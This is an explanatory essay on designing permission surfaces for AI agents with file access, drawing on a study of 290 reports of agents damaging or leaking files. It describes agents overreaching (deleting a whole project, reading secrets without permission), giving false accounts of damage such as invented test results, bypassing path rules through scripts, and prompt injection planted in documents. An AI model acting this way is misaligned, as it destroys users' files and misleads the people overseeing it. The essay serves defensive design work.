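# Permission surfaces for AI agents with file-system access: showing what an agent may read, propose and change

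## What a permission surface has to show

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or the command line. A local agent runs on the user's computer, where it can read files, suggest changes and make them. Most local agents today are coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have reached millions of users. It also collects 290 public reports of agents misusing the files they could reach. Other agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, handle ordinary documents, email and spreadsheets.

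A permission surface is everything in an agent's interface that shows or sets what the agent may do. It includes the folder chooser, the indicator of the current mode, the requests that interrupt a task, previews of changes, the list of rules and the record of what the agent did. Choosing a folder at the start is often a bigger decision than answering any single request ("Allow this command?"), though the requests are the part people notice.

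### An invented example: 240 household papers

Later sections return to this invented example. A user keeps 240 scanned household papers in one folder and asks an agent to rename the files by date and remove duplicates. A file of passwords is stored elsewhere on the same disk. The agent will propose 212 renames and 18 deletions and leave 10 files alone. One of the 18 files it proposes to delete is a signed contract that isn't a duplicate.

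Two things can go badly wrong here. The user can lose the contract through a mistake in the work they asked for, or the contents of the password file can leak even though the task doesn't require that file. These failures have little in common, so a control that prevents one may do nothing about the other.

### How the agent reaches the files

The model produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests such as "list the files in this folder". A program around the model, called the harness, runs these calls, so the model never accesses the disk directly. The harness is also where a product can allow a call, block it, or stop and ask the user.

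Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as OpenAI built it:

1. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call.
3. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the earlier text and sends the whole thing to the model again.
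4. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another call.

One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. For the household papers, an early call might list the 240 file names, and later calls would open the scans to find each one's date.

Step 3 matters a good deal for permissions because when an agent "opens" a file, the harness copies the contents into the model's context, the text the model works from. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a command to print README.md, and the file's text then appears in the next request to the model. Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the contents are sent to someone else's servers. Codex resends the accumulated history with each request, so text it read early in the task is sent again until the harness condenses the history to save space.

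Some products move more of the work off the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes sessions that run in the cloud and use a desktop app to reach only the local folders the user has connected. Anthropic's servers still process any local file the session opens.

By default, the harness runs tool calls with the user's own privileges. Anthropic writes in *How Claude Code works*, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Desktop operating systems do little to narrow this access. They separate one user account from another, but Alpert (2025) points out in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that in practice people do all their work under a single account. The operating system therefore gives the agent the same access to the password file as to the scanned bills. Alpert writes that there is no good way to allow access to everything except the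 password manager, the bank and a few files of credentials.

An agent can reach a file through built-in file tools or through the shell, and the harness can supervise the file tools much more closely. The harness itself implements these tools, which handle operations such as reading, writing and searching. Each call names a path, so the harness can check the path against its rules before anything happens. The shell tool passes a line of text to the operating system, which runs whatever program the line names. The harness can inspect the line, but inspecting it doesn't reveal everything the program will do.

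If the agent uses a built-in tool for each rename, the harness receives 212 calls, each with an old name and a new name. If the agent writes a small script and runs it, the harness receives one command, perhaps `python3 tidy.py`, which would look the same if the script also opened the password file. Harness developers try to close this gap. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rule against reading a path also applies to shell commands the harness recognises, such as `cat`, which prints a file. The rule doesn't apply to a Python script that opens the file itself. To block that, the user needs a sandbox, which is an operating-system restriction on the files and network a process can reach, whatever command it runs.

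A sandbox can also leave some file reads unrestricted. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026), the University of Vermont's guide for its staff and students, calls it the most common mistake to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads.

### Reading, proposing and changing

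An agent can have three kinds of access to files. Read access lets it open files and take their contents into the model's context. Proposal access lets it prepare changes that the user can inspect before they alter the real files. Change access lets it create, overwrite, move or delete real files.

A permission surface should separate reading from changing because they go wrong in different ways. Reading leaves the disk unchanged but can disclose information, and a disclosure can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues base their design on this, arguing that an agent that has read a secret "cannot unread it", so a system has to block the access before it happens. A system can prevent or reverse unwanted changes if it prepares for them. It can stage the agent's work, holding it apart from the real files until the user accepts it, or keep a copy of the old version. Without such preparation, a deleted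 contract may be impossible to recover.

A proposal requires only the user's attention. The tidy-up requires a fair amount of it, because the contract is one line among 230 proposed changes. But if the user gives up halfway down the list, all 240 papers are still where they were, under their old names.

Granting an agent one of these rights does not grant it the others. An agent that summarises letters needs to read them but doesn't need to change anything. An agent with change access but no read access could still delete the whole folder using only the file names. An agent that proposes renames by date must read the scans first, so a user who is promised that "nothing changes without your approval" still doesn't know what the agent has already read.

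Anthropic's guidance for Cowork uses a coarser division, into read tools and write tools, and treats write tools as inherently riskier because they can produce unwanted actions. That ranking seems right for the scans, since wrongly deleting a gas bill is worse than wrongly reading one. It fits the password file poorly, because losing the file would be a nuisance, but if its contents reached the wrong person, the user could lose every account listed in it. The same guidance does warn users to keep financial documents and credentials away from the agent, so it differs from this view only in emphasis. Still, a permission surface that treats reading as safe will tend to put its warnings on writes, even for files where reading is the greater risk.

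Existing products already set read and write rights differently, sometimes in ways a user wouldn't guess. In Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox by default let a shell command read almost the entire computer but write only in the current working folder and its subfolders. If the household user had started a session in the scans folder under those settings, any sandboxed command could have read the password file, though none could have deleted it.

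The obvious remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. For the household papers, it would mean access to only one folder. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that least privilege is difficult to apply to agents because their task isn't fixed. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's needs depend on whatever the user types next.

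### Telling the model, and stopping it

A user who worries about the password file might tell the agent, "Do not touch anything outside this folder." The model receives this instruction as text, along with everything else in its context, and will probably follow it. With a restriction, the harness or the operating system refuses access outside the folder, regardless of what the model tries to do.

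Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code, where instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

An agent can ignore an instruction or lose it. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that ignores "do not read my SSH key" (an SSH key is a file that works like a password for logging in to other computers). When a long session fills the context, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may leave out the instruction. A better model would help with the first problem but not the second.

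Training has a related limit. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something works only with some probability, which depends on the input and the context. They give the example of a hypothetical checker that correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time. That might be good enough for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who can keep trying could exploit the remaining 1%.

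The usual attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will process and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. A scanned letter in the household folder could carry a similar line telling the agent to find the user's passwords. David C explains that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

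In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) judge agents by criteria that James Anderson set out for the US Air Force in 1972. A check on access has to cover every route, resist tampering by whatever it governs, and be simple enough to verify. Rules written into a prompt fail all three criteria. A rule in a file tool does better, but it covers only that tool, and the agent may be able to bypass it through the shell. Li and colleagues consider a check that can be bypassed the most dangerous condition, worse than no check, because the system appears protected. That ranking is debatable, since a partial check still stops many honest mistakes, but the risk that it will mislead people looking at the screen is hard to dispute.

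### The same label, four different limits

Suppose the interface displays "Working in: Scans" throughout the tidy-up. The user would see the same label whichever of four ways the product enforced that limit. If the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, the password file is safe as long as the model complies. If it is a path rule in the built-in file tools, it holds until the agent runs a script. A sandbox with the defaults of May 2026 would prevent shell commands from changing the password file but would let them read it. If the product combines rules on the file tools with a sandbox that also blocks reading outside the folder, the label means roughly what the user takes it to mean.

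Showing a boundary and enforcing it are separate tasks, and a designer can do one without the other. If the screen shows a limit that the system doesn't enforce, users will believe their files are protected when they aren't. An enforced limit that isn't shown does protect the files, but users can't take it into account when deciding what else to allow because they don't know it exists.

Requiring an agent to ask permission is a kind of control. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. A limit on what it can touch should hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A rule about when it must ask leaves the decision to a person, so it protects a contract, for example, only if that person can tell from the request that the file is a contract.

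*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends permissions that are specific, understandable and tied to observable behaviour. "Working in: Scans" is understandable enough, but it isn't specific, because it doesn't separate reading from changing, and it gives the user nothing to observe. It would be more useful to tell the user that the agent can open and change files in Scans, that the system blocks it from opening anything else, and that any attempt will appear in the activity record.

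## How agents damage or expose files

The lost contract and the leaked passwords are invented, but people have reported many real cases like them. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in what they call the first systematic study of how agents misuse files. The study is a good guide to the kinds of failure a permission surface has to guard against, but much less useful for estimating how likely each one is.

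### Where the reports came from

Users filed 205 of the reports as GitHub issues, which are public complaints and requests on a software project's page. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

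The study then sorted the reports by how much had gone wrong. It classed 158 as incidents, in which an agent had done confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack the agent without necessarily hurting anyone. The other 83 were weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated effect. The study's figures on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits, so they mix real losses with demonstrations. Its figures on causes come from all 290 reports.

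The researchers first read 100 of the reports and worked out a set of categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels for the first 100 with their own and reviewed the other 190 by hand, adjusting the definitions as they went. Current models can sort short texts well, so the use of an agent is no reason to dismiss the results. But the paper doesn't report how often the agent and the researchers agreed, or list the search terms used to find reports, so small differences between the percentages probably don't mean much.

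### What happened to the files

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and exploits, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The study's percentages exclude reports that lacked the relevant detail. Overwriting is easy to underestimate because a file with the same name is still there. Some agents replaced working code with placeholders or cut files to zero bytes. In one case, a user asked Codex to read a folder, and it overwrote a research document with summaries. Renaming files in the household tidy-up carries a similar risk, though few people would think of it as destructive. If two gas bills have the same date and the agent gives both the same new name, the second can replace the first.

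In 42% of cases the harm reached outside the project, the folder in which the user had started the agent. It affected system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets such as credentials (13%). Confining the agent to the project folder, even perfectly, could therefore have prevented fewer than half of all cases. In the household example, it would protect the password file but not the contract, which is in the folder the agent is supposed to tidy. Secrets aren't always outside the folder. Programmers often keep passwords in a file called `.env` within the project, and Codex read such a file without permission while exploring a project to fix a test.

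An agent can also leave its folder by following a Windows junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another location. In one of the study's reports, Claude Code followed junctions while removing extra working copies of a project and deleted the user's Windows profile folders. The same thing seems to have happened again in September 2026, after the study ended. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that the deletion took just over 100 seconds. At more than 400 files a second, a stop button would not save much.

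Among the study's cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial). Users could easily undo the damage in 31% of cases, and in the other 29% recovery took substantial work, such as restoring from backups. Programmers have an advantage because they usually keep a version history with a tool called git, but that history is itself stored as files in the project folder. One agent ran a delete command in the wrong place and destroyed the history, along with at least 76 saved changes that the user hadn't uploaded anywhere.

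An agent is a poor source of information about damage it has done. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying. A false account does mislead the user, but a bug report can't show that the model intended to deceive.

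Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once, 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases in that last group, which typically involved credentials leaving the computer without any visible sign.

### Causes by role

The study traces the reported problems to the model, the harness and the user who reviews requests. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

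| Role | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instructions ignored or lost from the context | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | Checks that missed an action or blocked ordinary work | 147 |
| | Fixed rules that didn't suit the task | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Automatic approval | 80 |
| | Uninformative requests | 31 |

Model failures were mostly actions that didn't match what the user wanted. One user asked Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, even if the permissions allow it. Copilot needed permission to delete files for this task, so a setting that only granted or withheld that permission wouldn't have helped. Agents also overreach when they read files. One agent searched the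 user's entire home directory to find a file in the project.

The harness is supposed to catch such mistakes, but it contributed to more reports than the model did. Some checks on file tools or command text miss other actions with the same effect. Others obstruct ordinary work until the user turns them off. One Cursor user, with a task much like the household one, disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues blame rigid policy for this. The user needed to allow a few deletions, but turning off the protection allowed all of them.

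In the 80 reports that involved automatic approval, the agent acted without asking the user to review its actions. One person let Codex run fully automatically, and over two days it deleted personal photos, despite written rules that confined deletions to the project folder. In 31 reports, a few of which are also among the 80, the approval request gave the user too little information. Codex once asked a user to approve several chained commands but showed only the first. The study counts this under the user's role, though the user doesn't seem to have done anything wrong.

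The researchers attribute the use of automatic approval largely to having to answer hundreds of requests in a session, and to approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many similar requests. This is plausible, but a collection of complaints can't show how many people turned on automatic approval for these reasons.

### What the counts can't show

These numbers don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agent sessions lie behind the 290 reports or how many losses went unreported. The risk in a single session could be tiny or substantial. Comparisons are unreliable for the same reason. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, but if more than 28% of all sessions use it, it is underrepresented in them. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the two may differ in how many people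 use them and where those people complain.

The choice of sources also affects the results. A wiped drive is newsworthy, but users have little reason to report a permission request that prevented one. The collection includes one such near miss, in which Copilot proposed deleting a whole folder instead of moving a file and a permission request stopped it. People use GitHub issues to complain about a product, which probably inflates the harness's share of the causes. Some of the 290 reports describe no damage, such as a complaint that Codex on Windows asks for approval before every shell command.

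The 17% figure for leaked secrets could be too low or too high. It could be too low because people usually notice a lost folder but may never find out that their credentials leaked. It could be too high because it includes demonstrations by security researchers, in which nobody lost anything.

### When the files aren't code

Most of the reports concern software projects, whose owners are more likely than others to keep version histories and recognise a dangerous command. A few involve ordinary documents. Claude Code deleted years of teaching resources when a user asked it to reorganise a folder, although it was supposed to archive anything it couldn't categorise. Cowork destroyed 110 legal documents stored with iCloud, Apple's online storage service. iCloud can keep a file's contents online and leave only an empty placeholder on the disk. Cowork copied the placeholders and then deleted the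 originals.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described a similar loss in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. Renumbering pages shouldn't require deleting any documents, so a user would struggle to anticipate this failure. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, another online storage service, which had a copy outside the agent's work.

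An agent may not have caused the loss of a Swedish reality series reported in October 2026. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays an account from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that a production company had given an agent access to its server, where the agent wiped the finished edit. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that it had postponed the season to 2027 but denied that an agent had deleted the footage (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). It blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

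Unnamed sources are weak evidence, and so is a broadcaster's defense of its own production. Anyone compiling incidents from that week's headlines could easily have counted the season as a confirmed case of harm.

### What a permission surface must therefore do

Zhong and colleagues conclude that people and agents need to see what a command did to the files, to undo changes, and to block sensitive access before it happens. They built an experimental file system, YoloFS, to provide all three. The individual cases suggest some more specific requirements for a permission surface:

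- It should let the user protect sensitive files inside the chosen folder as well as outside it, and the system should block reading before any contents reach the model.
- It should keep changes reversible until the user has had time to inspect them. The means of recovery has to be out of the agent's reach, which a version history in the project folder isn't.
- It should show which files an action would affect and how, with overwriting as visible as deletion.
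- It should take its account of what happened from the harness or the operating system, because the agent's own message may be wrong.
- It should let the user permit one exception, such as deleting 17 genuine duplicates, without switching off protection for everything else.
- It should interrupt rarely enough that people still read the requests. A user who turns on automatic approval to escape them loses the protection of the useful requests too.

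## Choosing what the agent may read

A system can block a read only if someone has already decided what the agent may open. For the household papers, the agent should be allowed to open the 240 scans and nothing else. Most of the controls people have allow more than that, and many don't separate permission to read files from permission to change them.

### Where the contents go

With most software, a user can let an app read a file but stop it from sending the file anywhere. The Mac developer Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, worries less about read access because a firewall keeps most apps on Tsai's Mac off the network. A firewall is little help with a cloud agent, whose model runs on the provider's servers. The agent needs its connection to the provider to work, and it sends the contents of every file it opens over that connection.

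Sending the scans to the provider may be reasonable, since the model has to see a gas bill to find its date, but the user should still know that it happens. How long the provider keeps the contents, and whether it trains models on them, depends on its terms and often on the user's subscription. Anthropic tells Cowork users that it processes their files, but in a safety guide that many people won't read before they choose a folder.

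Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, a support page from November 2026, explains that an app with access to the whole disk can "read, change, delete, and export" the user's data without asking. That wording suits an ordinary app, but it doesn't mention that a cloud agent sends out the contents of each file it opens. A user who trusts the agent not to export anything could therefore agree without realising that reading a file involves exporting it.

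The files may also contain information about other people. In *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, Pogorelec (2026) reports Apple's point that broad access can compromise the privacy of the people a user messages. Household papers raise a similar problem, since the signed contract has another party and a letter from a hospital might be about a relative. The user can decide whether the agent reads these files, but can't really consent on behalf of the other people in them.

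File names also disclose information, from almost nothing in `scan_0143.pdf` to a good deal in `Divorce settlement draft.pdf`. The list of names enters the model's context before the agent opens any document, so an interface that counts only opened files as "read" will miss this disclosure.

Designers can also reduce how much of each file leaves the computer. A local program could find exact duplicates among the 240 papers by comparing their checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. The model wouldn't need to read the files for this. Two separate scans of the same bill would have different checksums, though, so the program would miss some duplicates that a model would catch.

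### From the whole disk to a single file

The table compares five ways of granting read access for the tidy-up. It assumes that the operating system or a sandbox enforces each limit.

| Grant | What the agent could open | The password file |
|---|---|---|
| Whole disk | Everything, including email, messages and photos | Exposed |
| A system folder, such as Documents | The scans, if they are there, and everything else in that folder | Exposed if it is in the same folder |
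| The Scans folder | The 240 papers and anything the user adds later | Safe |
| Files the user picks | Only those files | Safe |
| Whole disk with exclusions | Everything except the listed paths | Safe at its listed path, but any copies elsewhere are exposed |

Named system folders are a convenient unit for an operating system's permissions because every computer has them. Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required apps to get the user's consent before accessing files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists Desktop, Documents, Downloads and removable storage among the locations that macOS protects. The rules apply to each app and to command-line tools.

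These folders don't correspond to tasks, however. If Scans is inside Documents, approving Documents to give the agent the scans also exposes old tax returns, a half-written resignation letter and perhaps a password file. If the password file were in a folder the user created somewhere else, it might not have even this protection, because macOS mostly restricts access by location, not by how sensitive a file is.

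Apple has extended protection to some other folders without making this obvious. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai quotes someone who discovered by accident that macOS 27 blocks other programs from the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps. Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, could no longer open Firefox's profile folder. The protection is welcome, but users who haven't heard of it can't know which apps it covers.

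Choosing a folder suits the household task much better, but it also lets the agent read files added later. If the user saves a new bank letter to Scans while the agent still has access, the agent can open it. Picking the 240 files individually would leave the letter out, but the user would have to return to the file chooser whenever a paper arrived that the agent should handle.

### Apple's changes to Full Disk Access

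Full Disk Access is the macOS permission that lets an app bypass most of these protections. Apple intended it for backup software, but many other apps came to depend on it. The Eclectic Light Company notes that granting it is usually the simplest first fix when an app has trouble reaching a folder, which can leave many apps with access they don't need. Before the recent changes, an app that needed only some protected data had no way to ask for less. For example, Tsai's own app SpamSieve needs the user's email but not their messages or browsing history (Tsai, 2026, *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*).

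An app couldn't request Full Disk Access through a standard system prompt either. It could only open the right page of System Settings and guide the user through the steps. Users therefore relied mostly on the app seeking access to explain what they were granting.

The journalist Jason Aten reported that Muse, Meta's AI app, had accessed his messages, and insisted that he had not given it Full Disk Access. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, recorded the app's first run on a clean system and argued that Aten must have granted the permission, because Muse could otherwise have read the messages only by exploiting an unknown flaw in macOS. Tsai thinks Aten either forgot granting it or didn't understand it. Johnson's account of how macOS works is persuasive, but he is inferring what happened on Aten's computer. If Johnson is right, a technology journalist gave an agent access to his whole disk without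 knowing it.

Apple announced on 2 October 2026 that it would tighten the Full Disk Access permission (Bell, 2026, *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*). Apple said that some developers were exposing users' files, mail and messages without those users fully understanding it, and that more autonomous agents would make the risk much larger. The new controls appeared on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3.

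In that version, most apps that request Full Disk Access lead the user to a dialog whose default button is "Choose Folders". The user can then select protected folders to share, and the system continues to protect the rest. The other button is "Bypass System Protections". A user who clicks it has to confirm separately that the app will be able to read, change, delete and export all their data, view hidden and recently deleted photos, and browse websites as the user. Browsing as the user is presumably possible because a browser's files include the codes that keep its user logged in. The user then turns on the permission, enters a password and confirms once more.

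macOS 27.3 rightly makes it easier to give an agent access to certain folders than to the whole disk. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects experienced users to click through the warnings and give agents such as Codex the whole disk anyway. He thinks other people may become more willing to try agents they don't fully trust, now that they can limit them to certain folders. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither is based on observing people use the dialog.

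The folder option still has a serious gap because macOS, as Tsai points out, offers no read-only choice. A user who wants an agent to summarise letters must also give it permission to alter them, then rely on the harness or a separate sandbox to block any changes.

Apple's advice for choosing folders also suits ordinary apps better than agents. Apple tells users to check the app's setup instructions and, if still unsure, to contact the developer. The developer of a spam filter can say which folders it needs, but an agent's developer can't, because the folders it needs change with each task.

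Other routes to the same files remain open. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the changes apply only to new requests, so existing permissions stay in force. An agent that runs in Terminal normally has whatever access the user has given Terminal, so somebody who granted it the whole disk years ago may never see the new dialog. An agent can also reach data by operating other apps. A folder limit does little if the agent can tell the mail program to open a message and then read the window. macOS 27.3 has a separate permission for operating other apps, called System & App Protection Override, with its own choice between selected apps and everything. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) observes that an app with this permission can get at some protected data indirectly, even though it doesn't seem to receive Full Disk Access.

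The list of permitted apps is also incomplete. According to Viticci, Apple's own Siri AI has comparable access to the user's data but doesn't go through the same permission process or appear in the Full Disk Access settings. A user who checks that list to find out which assistants can read their messages will therefore miss Siri AI.

Apple has since addressed one of the main complaints, that apps in the November version could not tell the system which folders they needed. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes Private Folders, which lets an app request specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. Before the user agrees, the prompts show how many emails or messages the app could access, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026). These features are still in beta, and Apple may change them before release.

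Showing the number of items makes a grant more concrete. "41,000 emails" is harder to approve without thinking than "Mail". But a count doesn't show how sensitive the items are, and the household user's most dangerous file would add only one to the total.

### Windows and Cowork

*Apple Fortifies macOS Full Disk Access Against AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) reports that in late 2025, after a public backlash, Microsoft stopped giving agents on Windows 11 default access to folders and began asking for consent. The consent covers six personal folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos.

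Asking is better than assuming permission, but access to whole folders can't be limited to the files the household task needs. Even with a separate yes or no for each of the six, the user would still have to allow access to all of Documents or none of it. Someone whose scans are in Documents would do better to move the password file out first, or to keep the passwords in a password manager. A consent screen for whole folders should also show whether approval lets the agent change the files or only open them, since users can't tell from a folder's name.

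Cowork starts from a folder that the user chooses. When Anthropic introduced it in January 2026, the company said that Claude can read, edit and create files in that folder. For the tidy-up, the user could connect only Scans. This is much closer to least privilege than granting access to six system folders, although one choice again covers both reading and changing files.

Anthropic advises users to keep financial documents away from Cowork, but a folder of household papers is mostly financial documents, so a user who took the advice literally couldn't do the task. A more useful folder chooser would help the user separate the files the task needs from the rest. For example, before the user confirms, it could list the file types and subfolders and point out anything that looks like a store of passwords.

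### When picking a file is the grant

All of these designs make the user think about permissions separately from the work. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed building the grant of permission into something the user was going to do anyway. This would replace both the list of permissions an app presents at installation and the prompts that interrupt people later.

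They did this with what they called access control gadgets, which are buttons and other controls that the operating system supplies and an app places in its own window. For example, a messaging app that includes the system's camera button gets access to the camera only when the user presses the button to take a picture. The operating system must be sure that a person really pressed the button, so an app mustn't be able to press it itself or hide it under a picture of something else.

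A file chooser can grant access to a file as well as select it. Security researchers call this arrangement a powerbox. The app asks the operating system to open the chooser, which runs outside the app and can list files that the app can't see. When the user picks a file, the system gives the app access to that file and no other. macOS does this for apps that run in its app sandbox.

A user who has just picked `gas_march.pdf` has already shown which file they want the app to open, so a separate permission prompt is unnecessary. The user has no dialog to click through out of habit and doesn't need to understand paths or permission categories. It is hard to think of a better way to grant access to a single document, such as a lease the user wants an agent to summarise.

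After a user grants access, the system must still show it, and macOS often doesn't. Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access* discusses access that an app keeps after the user has shown an intention to open something. Tsai, an experienced Mac developer, had assumed that this access ended when the app quit, but the Mac writer Howard Oakley found that it lasts until the user runs a reset command and restarts the computer. Most users are therefore unlikely to guess correctly how long it lasts.

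### Files the agent discovers it needs

A file chooser works well when the user knows at the start which files the task requires, but agents often discover partway through that they need others. Suppose one of the household scans is an undated letter that begins "Further to your email of last Tuesday". The agent could date the letter by finding that email, but it can't read the email because the user picked only the scans.

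The product could give the agent wider access from the start, which would avoid an interruption but expose thousands of messages for the sake of one date. Alternatively, the agent could leave the letter's name unchanged and mention it at the end. For a renaming job this is probably the right choice, since one awkwardly named file does no harm.

The agent could also open a file chooser during the task and let the user find the email. This keeps the grant narrow, but the agent starts the action, so the user has to judge whether the request makes sense. In Roesner and colleagues' design, the user starts the action and grants permission by doing so. If the chooser opens with the agent's preferred file already selected, clicking "Open" is no different from clicking "Allow", and the user may do it just as absent-mindedly.

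Prompt injection makes this worse. A hidden line in a scanned letter could lead the agent to ask for the password file, give a plausible reason such as needing to "verify the account holder", and perhaps open the chooser in the right folder. The powerbox would work as intended, and the user would still hand over the passwords. A product can reduce this risk by never preselecting a file outside the original grant and by showing which document led the agent to ask.

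An agent that can operate the mouse and keyboard might pick the file itself. Picking a file therefore proves the user's intention only if the operating system can distinguish the user's clicks from the agent's, or prevents the agent from using the file chooser.

Picking a whole folder at the start is a reasonable compromise for tasks like the tidy-up. The agent can find what it needs among the 240 papers without asking about each one, and the user has to decide again only if it needs a file outside Scans. But choosing a folder is weaker evidence of what the user wants than choosing a file. Someone who picks Scans wants the agent to work on the papers there, and may have forgotten that they include last year's medical letters.

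### Exclusions inside and outside the folder

Exclusions let the user choose a folder and then block the agent from reading certain files or subfolders in it. Programmers need this for the `.env` files in a project, and an ordinary user might need it for a few scanned medical letters.

An exclusion is a valuable addition to a narrow grant, but it is unreliable as the only protection on a whole disk, because the agent can still read anything the user forgets to list. The household user might exclude `passwords.txt` and overlook `passwords old.txt`, the copy in last year's backup, or the browser's own store of logins. If the user instead grants access to specific folders and forgets one, the agent can't open a file it needs, and the user finds out at once.

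The system also has to apply an exclusion to the file itself, not just to one path to it. A shortcut inside Scans might lead to the password file under a different name, much as the Windows junctions led Claude Code into other folders. The system should follow links to the real file before checking the rule. It should also stop the agent from moving or copying an excluded file to a place where the rule no longer applies. The exclusion should cover scripts the agent runs as well as the built-in file tools.

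Products can exclude some folders by default. Folders that hold encryption keys, browser profiles and password databases have well-known locations, and few tasks require an agent to read them. Blocking them would protect people who don't know the files exist. A default list will miss a password file with an ordinary name, so users still need a simple way to add their own exclusions.

### What the household user should see

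For the tidy-up, a good grant would be the Scans folder, with reading blocked everywhere else and any medical letters excluded. If the system really enforces that, the interface could display this before the task starts:

> The agent can open the 240 files in Scans, and any you add while it is working. What it opens goes to the AI provider's servers. Your computer blocks it from opening files anywhere else.
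>
> Closed to the agent: Scans/Medical (6 files)

The second sentence belongs next to the folder's name, because the user makes the choice there. The third would be false under Claude Code's default sandbox settings of May 2026. An accurate version would be "Commands it runs can open almost any file on this computer".

The interface should make clear how much more a broader grant lets the agent read. For the Documents folder, it should show the total number of files alongside the 240 the task requires. For the whole disk, "This includes your saved passwords, email and messages" would be more useful to the household user than a total in the hundreds of thousands, which wouldn't mean much to anyone. The warning might also lead them to choose the folder instead.

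## Letting the agent propose changes before making them

Limiting what the agent can read protects the password file, but the agent still has to work in the folder that contains the contract. If it can only propose changes there, its mistakes don't affect the files until the user accepts them. The form of the proposal affects which mistakes the user can catch before accepting.

| Proposal | In the household tidy-up | What the user can check | What they can't |
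|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Rename the scans by date, then delete duplicates" | What the agent intends | Which files it will rename or delete |
| Diff of one edit | `scan_0143.pdf` becomes `2025-03-04 gas bill.pdf` | The content of that edit | Anything else the agent changes |
| Staged set of changes | All 212 renames and 18 deletions, ready but not yet applied | The whole effect on the files | What the agent has read or sent elsewhere |

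### Plans

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the files and writes a plan but isn't supposed to change anything else. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the data company's agent typically writes plans with three to eight steps, a way of checking the result and a list of the three to five most important files. The user can edit the plan before clicking a Build button. Cursor's *Plan mode* describes much the same process.

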